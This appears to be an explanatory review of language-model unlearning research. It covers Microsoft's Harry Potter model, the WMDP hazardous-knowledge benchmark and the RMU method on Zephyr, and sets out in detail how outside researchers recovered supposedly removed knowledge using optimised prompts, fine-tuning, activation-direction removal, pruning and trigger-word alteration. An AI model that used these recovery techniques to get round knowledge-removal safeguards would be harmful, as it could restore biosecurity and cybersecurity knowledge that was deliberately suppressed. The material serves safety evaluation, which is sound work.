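Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, ran a much smaller test in February and March 2024. He downloaded the model from Hugging Face and used a llama.cpp script to convert it to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. He ran it on a 2019 iMac with default settings. He doesn't give the converted copy's precision, so the weights may have been rounded, which can itself affect unlearning.

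Shostack put ten queries to the model. Two replies named Harry Potter and two came close. He asked the same question about the word "muggle" twice, telling the model not to make anything up. One reply referred to "the harry harris series by jasper fforde". The other correctly defined a muggle as a person without magical abilities, but attributed the term to "the Harry Potter book series by Terry Pratchett". When he asked about "he who shall not be named", the model replied with a video game character called Voldemar Grunther. Shostack says he had not read the whole paper before he started. He considers this an advantage, because otherwise he would probably have assumed that terms like "muggle" had already been dealt with. He also misquoted one of the series' best-known phrases, "the boy who lived".

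Shostack's ten queries are too few to support a percentage, and he doesn't claim one. The reply about muggles is still good evidence, because his question used the word without explaining it. He didn't optimise an attack or train the model, so the definition can only have come from the weights. He also got two different replies to the same question, which fits what Schwinn and colleagues found with repeated sampling. Because the model's replies vary, asking a question only once is a weak test.

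### Prompts too short to contain the answer

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, went further into the question of whether an attack supplies what it appears to extract. A search program can find a string of odd tokens that makes a model produce almost any text, including text the model has never seen. They therefore measure the length of the text against the length of the shortest prompt that produces it exactly:

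ratio = (tokens in the text) / (tokens in the shortest prompt found)

They call a text memorised if the ratio is above 1. They reason that a prompt shorter than the text has little room to encode it, so the rest must come from the weights. To find short prompts, they start with five random tokens and optimise them. If the model produces the text, they try again with one token fewer, and if it doesn't, they add five.

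The researchers checked the measure on texts that no model could have memorised: 100 strings of random tokens, and sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training. The search never found a prompt shorter than the target for any of these texts. By contrast, one of the models had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations. The controls show that the method does not produce false positives on unseen text, but the researchers ran them on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public, and not on Llama 2 or its unlearned version.

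They report that nearly as many of the true Harry Potter answers were compressible after unlearning as before. They also ran attacks that pushed the model towards an agreeable reply without giving it any information about the answer. These attacks drew out 57% of the Harry Potter responses from the original Llama 2 and 50% from the unlearned model. They probably tested the published checkpoint, but they name only Eldan and Russinovich's method and the base model, so they may have re-run the method themselves.

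Another of their tests compared the probabilities the model assigned to true and false answers to the same questions. Unlearning made the true answers less probable, but they remained clearly more probable than the false ones. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model that was never trained on the books might also assign higher probabilities to true answers if they are more natural English. They add that the model could answer correctly in Russian and say that Lynch and colleagues observed the same, but Lynch and colleagues report that the unlearned model scored well below Llama 2 in Russian. The difference may be because one group asked questions and the other judged completions.

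### Re-running the method

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) compares its own unlearning method with the Harry Potter model built on Llama 2 7B Chat. Like Lynch and colleagues, it finds that the model writes fluently but can still answer multiple-choice questions about the series. It also reports that RMU failed to erase Harry Potter from the same base model over a wide range of settings, though it notes that a more thorough search might find settings that work.

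To and Le re-ran the method on four base models in May 2025. They trained for ten passes, while Eldan and Russinovich used two for the unlearning step, so their models are not copies of Microsoft's. They gave each model 250 of the original 300 completion prompts, plus a question asking who Harry Potter is, and counted how many completions contained at least one correct Harry Potter reference that was not in the prompt. They then repeated the test, adding to each prompt a string of odd tokens that a search program had optimised to bring out Harry Potter references.

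| Base model | Original | After unlearning | After unlearning, with optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7% | 15.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 22.7% | 67.3% |

To and Le conclude that it is easier to extract knowledge from larger models, and that the unlearning hides knowledge more than it removes it. The two larger rises are hard to explain unless some of the knowledge remained. But with Llama 3.1 8B, the attacked model scored higher than the original, which suggests that the optimised tokens were adding something. The original model was tested without such tokens, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

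The results for OPT-2.7B, an older open model from Meta, show the problem most clearly. The original model produced no correct references, yet the unlearned version produced some for 13 of the 251 prompts under attack. Either the attack reached knowledge that ordinary prompts had missed even in the original, or it introduced some of the references itself. The second explanation is plausible because the search pushes the model towards an opening such as "Let's meet a famous wizard! Harry Potter is", and the judge's rules count the name Harry Potter as a reference if the prompt did not include it. A successful attack could therefore score a point just by producing its own target phrase. To and Le could have checked this with ICLM-7B, a model whose pretraining did not include the series. They used it as a reference for another measure but did not report running the attack on it.

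### The case for the model

On the Familiarity metric, the unlearned model scored lower than Llama 2 in every comparison that Lynch and colleagues ran, including those with jailbreak prompts, added context and fine-tuning. They also tested the simplest alternative to unlearning, which is to instruct a model to behave as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter. They instructed both models, once directly and once by saying that the user was hiding the knowledge from copyright lawyers. The instructions lowered Llama 2's score, but not to the level of the unlearned model, and hardly changed the unlearned model's score. This means that the fine-tuning used for unlearning did more than teach the model to pretend ignorance. Schwarzschild and colleagues give another reason to prefer unlearning to an instruction. When they told Llama 2 not to give famous quotations, a few optimised tokens were enough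 to make it produce one anyway.

To and Le's re-run on Llama 2 7B, their closest model to the published one, also held up fairly well. Even with the optimised tokens, the model produced correct references for 8.4% of the prompts, about a quarter of the original's rate without an attack. Its average score on nine general benchmarks was 0.5749, against 0.5769 for the original. Two methods that lower the probability of the unwanted text reduced the same base model's average to 0.387 and 0.352 and made its writing incoherent.

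The fine-tuning made the model much less likely to write about Harry Potter unprompted, with little loss of general ability. That may be most of what a company wants if it is worried about its chatbot drifting into Rowling's world. But it falls well short of the model card's claim that the model has lost even Wikipedia-level knowledge. The best evidence against that claim required no further fine-tuning or optimised input. Shi and colleagues got the name of Hagrid's spider from the published model by asking for it, and Shostack got the meaning of "muggle" on his second try.

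The tests are much weaker evidence of how much of the knowledge remains. Several of the higher figures come from attacks with many attempts or from fine-tuning on the books, and none of the tests on Microsoft's released model included a model that had never been trained on the books. Such a model would show how many correct answers come from guessing, surface cues in the questions or the attack itself. Until someone runs that comparison, the 30.9% that Schwinn and colleagues recovered is probably best treated as an upper estimate of what their attack extracted from the weights on those 55 questions, though stronger attacks might extract more.

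## How did RMU change Zephyr, and what did its authors claim?

Testing a model for hazardous knowledge in public is harder than testing it for Harry Potter, because a good list of questions and answers about weapons would itself help people build them. Li and colleagues therefore had to design a test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), before they could show that unlearning worked. It has 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four possible answers, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions stand in for dangerous knowledge without stating it.

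### How they built the test

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. For each field, they first described the stages of an attack and what an attacker would need to know at each. They sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is ordinary biology and computer science, which a model should keep. The highest would directly help an attacker, so they left it out of the test. WMDP covers the middle level, which consists of facts that lead up to the most dangerous knowledge, closely resemble it or make up one part of it. Li and colleagues expected that removing the middle level from a model would also remove much of the highest.

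When Li and colleagues announced the test in March 2024, it had 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. About two thirds of the cybersecurity questions were about finding vulnerabilities and building attacks on them, which the researchers considered the hardest stage for attackers and one where language models might help a great deal. They had cut the total to 3,668 questions by the time they published the work at ICML, a machine learning conference.

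At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question. The team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biosecurity and chemistry, so two more specialists reviewed every question in those fields. Outside lawyers helped the team check the questions against US export controls.

The team removed 122 biosecurity questions during filtering and kept them as a private test. Zephyr and Yi-34B, a larger open model from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored about the same on these as on the public biosecurity questions, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. The result supports that, but the private questions came from the same project and have the same format, so they can't show whether a model would be useful to someone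 planning an attack.

### What a multiple-choice score can show

To score a model, the testing software checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability and counts that letter as its answer. The model writes nothing and can't decline to answer. Random guessing scores 25%.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be harmless, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. They also acknowledge that many biosecurity questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model could score well from memory. They add that the test doesn't measure whether a model would give useful help at the right moment, and that its questions are fixed while threats change. They warn that relying on WMDP alone could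 create a false sense of safety after unlearning.

Their argument about low scores works best for a model that never learned the material. A model trained to malfunction on hazardous text could also score 25%, even with the facts still in its weights, because it has to process the question before it can pick the right letter. This distinction matters for RMU because of how the method works.

### From a novice's activations to a random direction

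RMU is the successor to CUT, the method in the first release. Both change a model's activations on hazardous text, but towards different targets. For CUT, Li and colleagues ran the original model on two sentences, one describing it as a novice in some topic and the other as an expert. They treated the difference between the two sets of activations as the direction of not knowing the topic, then trained the model to move its activations on hazardous text in that direction.

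RMU uses a single random direction and needs no such sentences. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* notes that this direction stays the same throughout training. The team simplified CUT into RMU in April 2024, according to a copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software.

If a random direction works about as well as the novice direction, the novice direction probably contributed little. Switching to a random direction also weakens the original rationale, because a novice's activations might plausibly make a model answer like a novice, but there is no reason to expect a random direction to do so.

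### Which weights change

Zephyr passes each token through 32 layers in turn. Each layer updates the token's activation, a list of 4,096 numbers. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Another, called the MLP or feed-forward part, works on each token separately.

RMU measures its loss at one layer, ℓ, and adjusts only that layer and the two before it. On Zephyr, ℓ is 7, so training changes layers 5, 6 and 7. Within those layers it changes only the MLP weights, because Li and colleagues think a model encodes knowledge in its MLPs. They found that this was enough, and it saves memory on large models. The other 29 layers of Zephyr RMU should be the same as in Zephyr 7B beta, and so still store whatever knowledge they stored before unlearning.

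### The loss

As in CUT, the full loss is *L* = *L*_forget + α · *L*_retain. In RMU the two terms are:

*L*_forget = average over tokens *t* in hazardous text of ‖*M*_updated(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

*L*_retain = average over tokens *t* in ordinary text of ‖*M*_updated(*t*) − *M*_frozen(*t*)‖²

The symbols mean the following:

- *M*_updated(*t*) is the activation of token *t* at layer ℓ in the model under training.
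- *M*_frozen(*t*) is the activation of the same token in an untouched copy of the original model.
- *u* is the random direction, a list of 4,096 numbers with a total length of 1.
- *c* is a number that sets how far along *u* the target lies. On Zephyr it is 6.5.
- ‖ ‖² is squared distance: subtract the two lists number by number, square each difference and add up the squares.
- α is the weight on the retain term. On Zephyr it is 1,200.

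The target *c* · *u* is the same for every token, so the forget term is smallest when all hazardous text produces that same activation. Training alternates between biosecurity and cybersecurity text so that the model unlearns both at once.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the random direction were *u* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. With *c* = 6.5, the target *c* · *u* is (3.9, 5.2). Before training, a token from a hazardous paper has the activation (2, −1) and a token from Wikipedia has (1, 2). These activations are invented, but *c* and α are the values used for Zephyr.

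| | Hazardous token | *L*_forget | Wikipedia token | *L*_retain | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, −1) | 42.05 | (1, 2) | 0 | 42.05 |
| Halfway to target, small side effect | (2.95, 2.1) | 10.51 | (1.1, 2.1) | 0.02 | 34.51 |
| Halfway to target, larger side effect | (2.95, 2.1) | 10.51 | (1.2, 2.2) | 0.08 | 106.51 |

At the start, the forget term is (2 − 3.9)² + (−1 − 5.2)² = 42.05, and the retain term is zero because the model hasn't changed. Moving the hazardous token halfway to the target cuts the forget term to a quarter, about 10.5. If the same change to the weights shifts each number for the Wikipedia token by 0.1, the retain term is only 0.02, but multiplying it by 1,200 adds 24 to the loss. The total is then about 34.5, still lower than at the start. If the shift is 0.2, the weighted retain term is 96, and the total is higher than at the start.

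If the side effect in this example always grew in proportion to the main effect, training would stop well before the hazardous token reached its target. With the smaller side effect, the loss is 42.05(1 − *s*)² + 96*s*², where *s* is the fraction of the way to the target that the token has moved, and it is lowest when *s* is about 0.30. To go further, training has to find weight changes that affect hazardous text but barely affect Wikipedia text. It can do this only if the model already represents the two kinds of text differently at layers 5 to 7, which is probably why Li and colleagues got better results with a retain set unlike the forget set.

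The loss does not refer to right or wrong answers. After layer 7, the remaining 25 layers produce a reply from activations that have lost much of what distinguished one hazardous token from another. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* gives a mathematical argument that this kind of steering lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical replies.

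### What the forget set contained

Li and colleagues did not train on the WMDP questions, but the biosecurity forget set includes the papers the question writers used as sources, so the test is not fully independent of the training. A low score on WMDP-Bio shows that the unlearning carries over from papers to questions about them, but is weaker evidence that it extends to the rest of the field.

For cybersecurity, the team collected GitHub documents by keyword and had another language model rate how much technical detail about attacks each passage contained. They kept only passages that scored 9 or 10 out of 10.

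The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. In the first release, CUT lowered Zephyr's biosecurity score by 36 points but its chemistry score only from 44.2% to 40.5%, so the effect was fairly specific to the targeted fields.

### The published scores

The Center for AI Safety lists four scores for the published model on its model card. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade a model's replies in short conversations on a ten-point scale. WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages.

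| Test | Zephyr, original | Zephyr after RMU | Yi, original | Yi after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 | 7.65 | 7.59 |

The Yi figures come from the model card for the Center for AI Safety's *Yi 34B Chat RMU*. The center's *WMDP Benchmark* page on the Hub, which gathers the project's files, also lists an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a 47-billion-weight model from Mistral AI. According to that page, all three RMU models were last updated on 24 April 2024.

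Random guessing scores 25%, so the drops are larger than they look. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random, Zephyr's score of 63.7% would mean that it knew about 52% of the biosecurity answers, and Zephyr RMU's 31.2% would mean that it knew about 8%. In cybersecurity, the share would fall from about 25% to 4%. This estimate is crude, because language models can often rule out one or two options, but it suggests that RMU eliminated more than four fifths of the knowledge the test could measure in each field.

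RMU seems to have reduced Zephyr's general ability only slightly, lowering its scores by one percentage point on MMLU and 0.23 on MT-Bench. It clearly harmed Yi's general ability less than CUT, which had lowered Yi's scores by 3.9 points on MMLU and 0.54 on MT-Bench in the first release.

Li and colleagues found that CUT also damaged Zephyr's knowledge of related subjects. Its score on MMLU's virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below guessing, and its computer security score dropped from 63% to 50%. College biology barely changed (65.3% to 64.6%), and college computer science fell by three points. The MMLU average covers 57 subjects, so even a total loss in virology and computer security would hardly change it. The researchers say that the method unlearns too much, and they attribute this to the retain set, because Wikipedia text gives the training little information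 about which parts of virology to keep.

They also compared CUT with three earlier unlearning methods on Zephyr. LLMU lowered the biosecurity score by 6 points and MMLU by 13, and SSD lowered them by 10 and 17. SCRUB lowered the biosecurity score further, to about 45%, but its effect on conversation is unclear because the paper gives its MT-Bench score as 7.09 in one table and 1.43 in the other. SCRUB and SSD were originally methods for image classifiers, so they were not especially strong baselines. RMU has since become a standard baseline itself. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower WMDP scores than RMU's on Zephyr 7B, with slightly higher MMLU.

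### The authors' own robustness checks

A model might hold knowledge that its answers don't show, so Li and colleagues trained probes to pick the correct option from the model's activations. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, tested them on the other half, and tried every layer. The probes did only slightly better than guessing on both Zephyr and Yi. They concluded that RMU does more than hide the knowledge superficially.

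The result is good evidence that the answers are hard to read from the model's activations. It is weaker evidence that the weights no longer hold them, because a probe reads only what the model computes for a given question. If layers 5 to 7 scramble the question, the later layers may never get the input they need to recall the fact, and a probe on their activations would find nothing even if their weights still held it. The probes were also linear, meaning they could only add up weighted activations, so they might miss an answer encoded in a more complicated way.

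For their second check, they used GCG, an attack that adds a string of optimised tokens to the question. They reworded one biosecurity question and one cybersecurity question so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer them. GCG got the original to answer both within 50 steps. After 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, the unlearned Yi still produced gibberish.

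Li and colleagues describe this as a qualitative experiment and call the result a signal of resilience. Two questions are too few to support a much stronger conclusion, and they did not run the attack on Zephyr. The gibberish suggests that the model could no longer process the question, since a model that had only lost the knowledge would presumably have written a fluent wrong answer, as Microsoft's model does about Harry Potter. In the introduction to the revised paper, however, Li and colleagues claim more broadly that probes and adversarial attacks cannot recover the unlearned knowledge.

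The third check was the relearning experiment on Mistral 7B, where further training restored the cybersecurity score after CUT. The experiment used Mistral because Zephyr, which had already been trained to follow instructions, was hard to fine-tune on plain text. The version of the paper that describes CUT is inconsistent about which text was used for the further training. The main text says it was the cybersecurity retain set, which consists of ordinary computing documents, but the figure caption says it was the forget set. Ordinary documents would have taught the model little about attacks, so if those were used, the knowledge must have survived in the weights. If the forget set was used, the model could have learned the material again. Either way, the result shows that someone with the weights and suitable text can restore the score.

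### Where they expected unlearning to help

Li and colleagues see unlearning as a second line of defence, behind refusals, for models offered through an interface. If a user got past a refusal with a jailbreak, the model would lack the hazardous knowledge. They also consider customers who fine-tune a model through the company's interface to make it harmful. Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge, but the company can unlearn again after the customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the model.

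They add that the company would have to check the identity and intentions of anyone it approves to use the full model. They think this kind of access is particularly important in cybersecurity, where defenders need most of the same knowledge as attackers. They think biosecurity has more knowledge that is mainly useful for attack, such as the history of weapons programmes, and they expect unlearning to be of most practical use there.

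Their position on open weights is less consistent. They list removing hazardous knowledge from a model before release as one way unlearning could reduce risk, so that models built from it don't unintentionally keep that knowledge. That could help with accidental spread, for example when a developer adapts an open model for customer service. It would not stop anyone who wanted the knowledge back, and they concede that if open models become as capable as closed ones, their work does not address that risk.

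## What did outside tests find in Zephyr RMU?

Li and colleagues could not recover hazardous knowledge from their RMU models with either probes or an optimised prompt. Outside researchers had the weights of both Zephyr RMU and the original Zephyr 7B beta, so they could compare the two models' internals. In 2024 one group restored Zephyr RMU's biosecurity score to the original's level without changing any weights.

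### Noise after layer 7

In July 2024, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai posted *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note on an early comparison that took them a few days. They gave the original Zephyr and the published Zephyr RMU the same hazardous prompts and recorded the activations at the last token. The activations began to differ sharply right after layer 7, where RMU applies its loss, and Zephyr RMU's also became much larger there. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that Zephyr RMU adds a large, roughly constant "junk" vector to its activations when the text looks hazardous and barely changes them otherwise. The later layers can't process activations dominated by this vector, so the model writes gibberish.

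If this is right, removing the junk should repair the model. They estimated the junk's direction from the difference between the two models' average activations, separately for biology and cybersecurity, and then stopped Zephyr RMU from writing anything in those two directions. The model produced fluent sentences again. On WMDP, it recovered about 71% of the gap between the two models in biosecurity and about 45% in cybersecurity.

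Arditi and Chughtai called the loss that was reversed shallow and the remaining loss deep. They guessed that the deep loss occurred because RMU had redirected some neurons to produce junk, so those neurons could no longer perform their original function. Their preliminary experiments on this were inconclusive.

### The broadest test of the published file

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) went much further in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They downloaded Zephyr RMU from the Hub, so their results apply to the published file. For comparison, they also trained two models from Zephyr 7B beta. They trained one with NPO, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of unwanted answers, and the other with DPO, a common form of safety training, to make it refuse hazardous questions.

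They counted unlearning as a failure if even one method could recover significant accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that has very little to do with the hazardous knowledge. They scored the models in the usual way for WMDP.

| Test on WMDP-Bio (1,273 questions) | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B beta, original | 64.4 | |
| Zephyr RMU, no intervention | 29.9 | 0% |
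| Zephyr RMU, answers read from the best intermediate layer | 31.8 | 6% |
| Zephyr RMU, fine-tuned on 10 ordinary biology texts | 61.6 | 92% |
| Zephyr RMU, fine-tuned on 5 texts from the forget set | 62.4 | 94% |
| Zephyr RMU, one direction per layer removed from the activations | 64.7 | all |
| Zephyr RMU, 0.9% of the weights removed | 54.0 | 70% |
| Zephyr RMU, optimised text placed before each question | 53.9 | 70% |

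The last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the 34.5 points that separate the two models. When Łucki and colleagues repeated the tests with Zephyr's chat formatting, the scores changed by at most about three points and the pattern was the same. Fine-tuning, direction removal and pruning each did little harm to general ability. Zephyr RMU scored between 56.5% and 58.0% afterward on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, compared with 57.1% before.

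The cybersecurity results were similar, but the original model scored only 42.6%, so there was less to recover. Zephyr RMU scored 27.7%, and fine-tuning, direction removal and pruning each raised its score to between 41.6% and 41.8%.

### Where the knowledge sits

The logit lens was the only test in the table that found almost nothing. A language model normally converts only its last layer's activations into scores for each possible next token, and the logit lens applies that step to earlier layers. In the original Zephyr, the right answers become readable at layer 19 of 32. In Zephyr RMU, accuracy stays close to guessing at every layer. This agrees with the probes that Li and colleagues trained, and it rules out the possibility that the model computes the answer in earlier layers and suppresses it near the end. The DPO model seems to do some of this, since the logit lens got 48.2% from it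 when its ordinary score was 27.9%.

Like the probes, though, the logit lens can miss a fact that the weights still hold.

Fine-tuning tests this more directly. Training on ten ordinary biology texts raised the score by almost 32 points, or about 400 more correct answers. Ten texts can't have taught the model 400 facts, particularly as they came from the retain set, which Li and colleagues had assembled to exclude the hazardous material, so the facts must have been in the weights already. The earlier experiment on Mistral 7B left this question open because its description didn't make clear which text had restored the score. Training on 1,000 texts from the retain set restored Zephyr RMU's score completely.

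Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests put substantial new information into the model, so testers may be measuring knowledge the model gained from the test itself. This objection applies to some extent to the table row with five forget-set texts, since WMDP's question writers used papers from that set as sources. It applies much less to the row with ten retain-set texts, and hardly at all to the removal of a direction, which doesn't train the model on any new text.

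### What removing a direction does

To remove a direction from an activation, the tester measures how far the activation extends along that direction and subtracts that amount. For an activation *a* and a direction *r* of length 1, the result is

*a* − (*a* · *r*) *r*

where *a* · *r* multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products.

Suppose again that activations had only two numbers, and that RMU pushed hazardous text towards the target (3.9, 5.2), which lies along *r* = (0.6, 0.8). Before unlearning, a hazardous token has the activation (2, −1). Training moves it halfway to the target, to (2.95, 2.1). Its component along *r* is now 0.6 × 2.95 + 0.8 × 2.1 = 3.45, and subtracting 3.45 × *r* leaves (0.88, −0.66). The same operation on the original activation leaves (1.76, −1.32), which is twice as large and points the same way. The information that distinguished this token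 from others is therefore still there, at half its original strength.

If training had moved the token all the way to the target, the subtraction would have left (0, 0), and the tester could not have recovered the token's meaning at this layer. Training evidently stopped well short of that in Zephyr RMU, because removing one direction from each layer's activations, which have 4,096 numbers, restored the full score. RMU had therefore added noise to the original signal without erasing it.

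Given this result, most of what had looked like deep unlearning was probably noise that an earlier, simpler intervention had missed. The method in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* used a single direction for each subject throughout the model, and Łucki and colleagues reported a score of 54.2% for it on WMDP-Bio, which closes about 70% of the gap. When they estimated a separate direction for each layer, they closed the whole gap in biosecurity and about 93% of it in cybersecurity.

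Łucki and colleagues found that intervening at layers 5, 6 and 7, the ones RMU had changed, was enough. Removing the direction at layer 7 alone gave 56.7%. These results indicate that the unlearning is almost entirely in those three layers and that the knowledge is largely elsewhere.

They used the original Zephyr to estimate these directions, but a company that unlearns a private model would not publish the original. They therefore tried again with only Zephyr RMU, comparing its activations on hazardous and harmless text. That gave between 52.5% and 54.6%, and MMLU fell by three to five points. An attacker without the original would close less of the gap, but still most of it.

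### Removing weights and optimising prompts

Łucki and colleagues looked for weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general ability, then pruned 0.9% of the model's weights by setting them to zero. Pruning could not restore knowledge the model had lost, so the gain of 24 points suggests that the pruned weights were producing the noise.

Łucki and colleagues also revisited GCG, the attack that had failed against Yi. GCG searches for odd text that makes a model begin its reply with particular words. They found that this search fails once the noise is present, because Zephyr RMU can't continue sensibly even from a correct opening. When they wrote part of the right answer for the model, it still produced gibberish. They then searched instead for text that would keep the noise from starting. Using six questions, they found a passage that raised the score on the whole test to 53.9%.

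So GCG failed earlier because of a limit of the attack, and its failure is little evidence that the model was resilient. Łucki and colleagues warn that, for this reason, unlearning by noise can produce misleadingly good results against standard GCG.

They conclude that current unlearning methods are not fundamentally different from safety training, since both can be undone in the same ways. Fine-tuning, direction removal, pruning and optimised prompts each recovered a higher biosecurity score from Zephyr RMU than from the safety-trained DPO model. Zephyr RMU held up better only against the logit lens. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the NPO and DPO models had lost six and eight points on MMLU, and some of their drop in biosecurity score may come from general damage that no attack could repair.

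### Why edits to early layers can act as a trigger

RMU changed only three of Zephyr's 32 layers. If facts about biology are spread over many layers, an edit this small can't delete them, but it can change what reaches the later layers.

The early layers of a language model mostly process surface features, such as which words are present. Each MLP neuron has input weights, which determine what activates it, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the activation. Arditi and Chughtai point out that the RMU code changes only the output weights. Neurons that already responded to the vocabulary of virology, for example, still respond to it but now add noise. The model already had a detector for hazardous text, so training did not have to create one.

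The loss also explains why the noise persists. Its forget term covers every token in a hazardous document, including words like "the" and "of". To lower the loss on these common words, the model has to carry a signal forward from the words that identified the document as hazardous. Łucki and colleagues observed this in one exam-style question. They measured the cosine similarity between its tokens' activations after layer 7, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The tokens at the start were moderately similar to one another and very different from the later ones. From a fragment of one technical term onwards, nearly all the similarities between tokens were above 0.8. The original model showed no such change.

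Certain words can trigger the unlearning in Zephyr RMU even when the question is harmless. When Łucki and colleagues asked the model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it started with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", and a few lines later was repeating meaningless fragments. Words such as "viruses" and "pathogens" had the same effect. The researchers think each slightly suspicious word in the reply adds more noise, which makes the next words worse.

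The 2026 work on side effects comes from re-runs of RMU. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied RMU and 11 other methods to several models and measured the changes on three kinds of text: the material to forget, related material from the same field that the model should keep, and Wikipedia articles. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU did not change perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on the Wikipedia articles. It raised perplexity to about 100 times its original level on the related material and about 10,000 times on the material to forget.

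They also measured how much RMU changed the sensitivity of the model's loss to each weight. The change was 7.05% for the forget text and 6.04% for the related text, with uncertainties of 0.32 and 1.19 points, so the two are hard to tell apart. By Ataee and Triantafillou's rules, RMU still counts as partially localised on this model, a better result than many competing methods got. Some of the damage to neighbouring knowledge was visible from the start, in Zephyr's virology score after CUT, RMU's predecessor. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, argues that unlearning generally causes such losses of harmless knowledge and that standard benchmarks miss them.

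A researcher who worked on the WMDP paper replied to Arditi and Chughtai's note that the paper had mostly been concerned with customers who fine-tune a model through a company's interface. The researcher wondered whether RMU should still count as an unlearning method and suggested that "circuit breaking" might be a better name. That term describes a defence that interrupts a model when it starts to produce harmful output, and it doesn't imply that the model has lost the knowledge.

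### Tests that failed

Łucki and colleagues tried several simple ways to extract hazardous knowledge from Zephyr RMU. They paraphrased questions to avoid suspicious words, translated them into less common languages, added harmful examples to the prompt and altered the chat formatting. None of these helped significantly. They also broke up words by inserting characters at regular intervals, testing 13 kinds of alteration at six frequencies. The model then seemed somewhat more willing to discuss hazardous topics in conversation, but its WMDP accuracy hardly changed.

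Altering the text worked only when they used the model's activations to decide where to change it. Changing just the words that set off the noise brought Zephyr RMU to within 2.2 points of the original Zephyr on the same altered questions. The difference between targeted and untargeted changes is good evidence that specific words trigger the noise, because the questions kept their meaning and the model's weights stayed the same.

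Łucki and colleagues also gave the altered questions to the Center for AI Safety's RMU version of Mixtral, and its accuracy rose by up to 29%. Mixtral and Zephyr both derive from Mistral AI's models, so this may be weak evidence about unrelated models. But it raises a problem for RMU in the setting Li and colleagues designed it for, where attackers can't see inside a company's model. An attacker might be able to prepare questions on an open model and then use them on the company's.

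In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and another method, LLMU, from the outside, using techniques such as giving the model worked examples before the question. Łucki and colleagues describe the results as a moderate recovery in one place and as a failure to elicit the knowledge in another. Either way, Doshi and Stickland recovered much less than Łucki and colleagues did by working inside the model.

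### Eighteen ways to ask the same question

The most systematic test of prompts is *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025). It covers eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families, including the published Zephyr RMU. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to rewrite the WMDP biosecurity questions as conversations or poems, replace or remove technical terms, and translate the questions. They also put unrelated filler text in one of three languages before the unchanged question. They tested Zephyr RMU on 18 altered versions of the test and most of the other models on ten.

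| Model and method | Original wording | Lowest after changes | Highest after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, RMU (published file) | 30.7 | 26.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 27.7 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TAR | 27.8 | 27.6 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, PB&J | 32.3 | 30.1 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, RR | 32.4 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, ELM | 30.2 | 28.7 | 55.1 |
| Mistral 7B, ELM | 28.9 | 28.4 | 47.2 |
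| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM | 33.0 | 29.9 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 34.5 | 29.0 | 59.2 |

All figures are percentages of correct answers, counting the most probable letter as the model's answer. ELM is the method from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, and TAR, PB&J and RR are other methods for removing or blocking knowledge.

RMU held up on both models. On Llama 3 8B, eight of the ten altered versions scored within 0.6 points of the original wording. The other two, a conversation and a poem, scored lower, close to guessing. ELM held up against most of the changes but failed badly against one of the filler texts on all four models. Since that text contained no biology, the knowledge must have been in ELM's weights.

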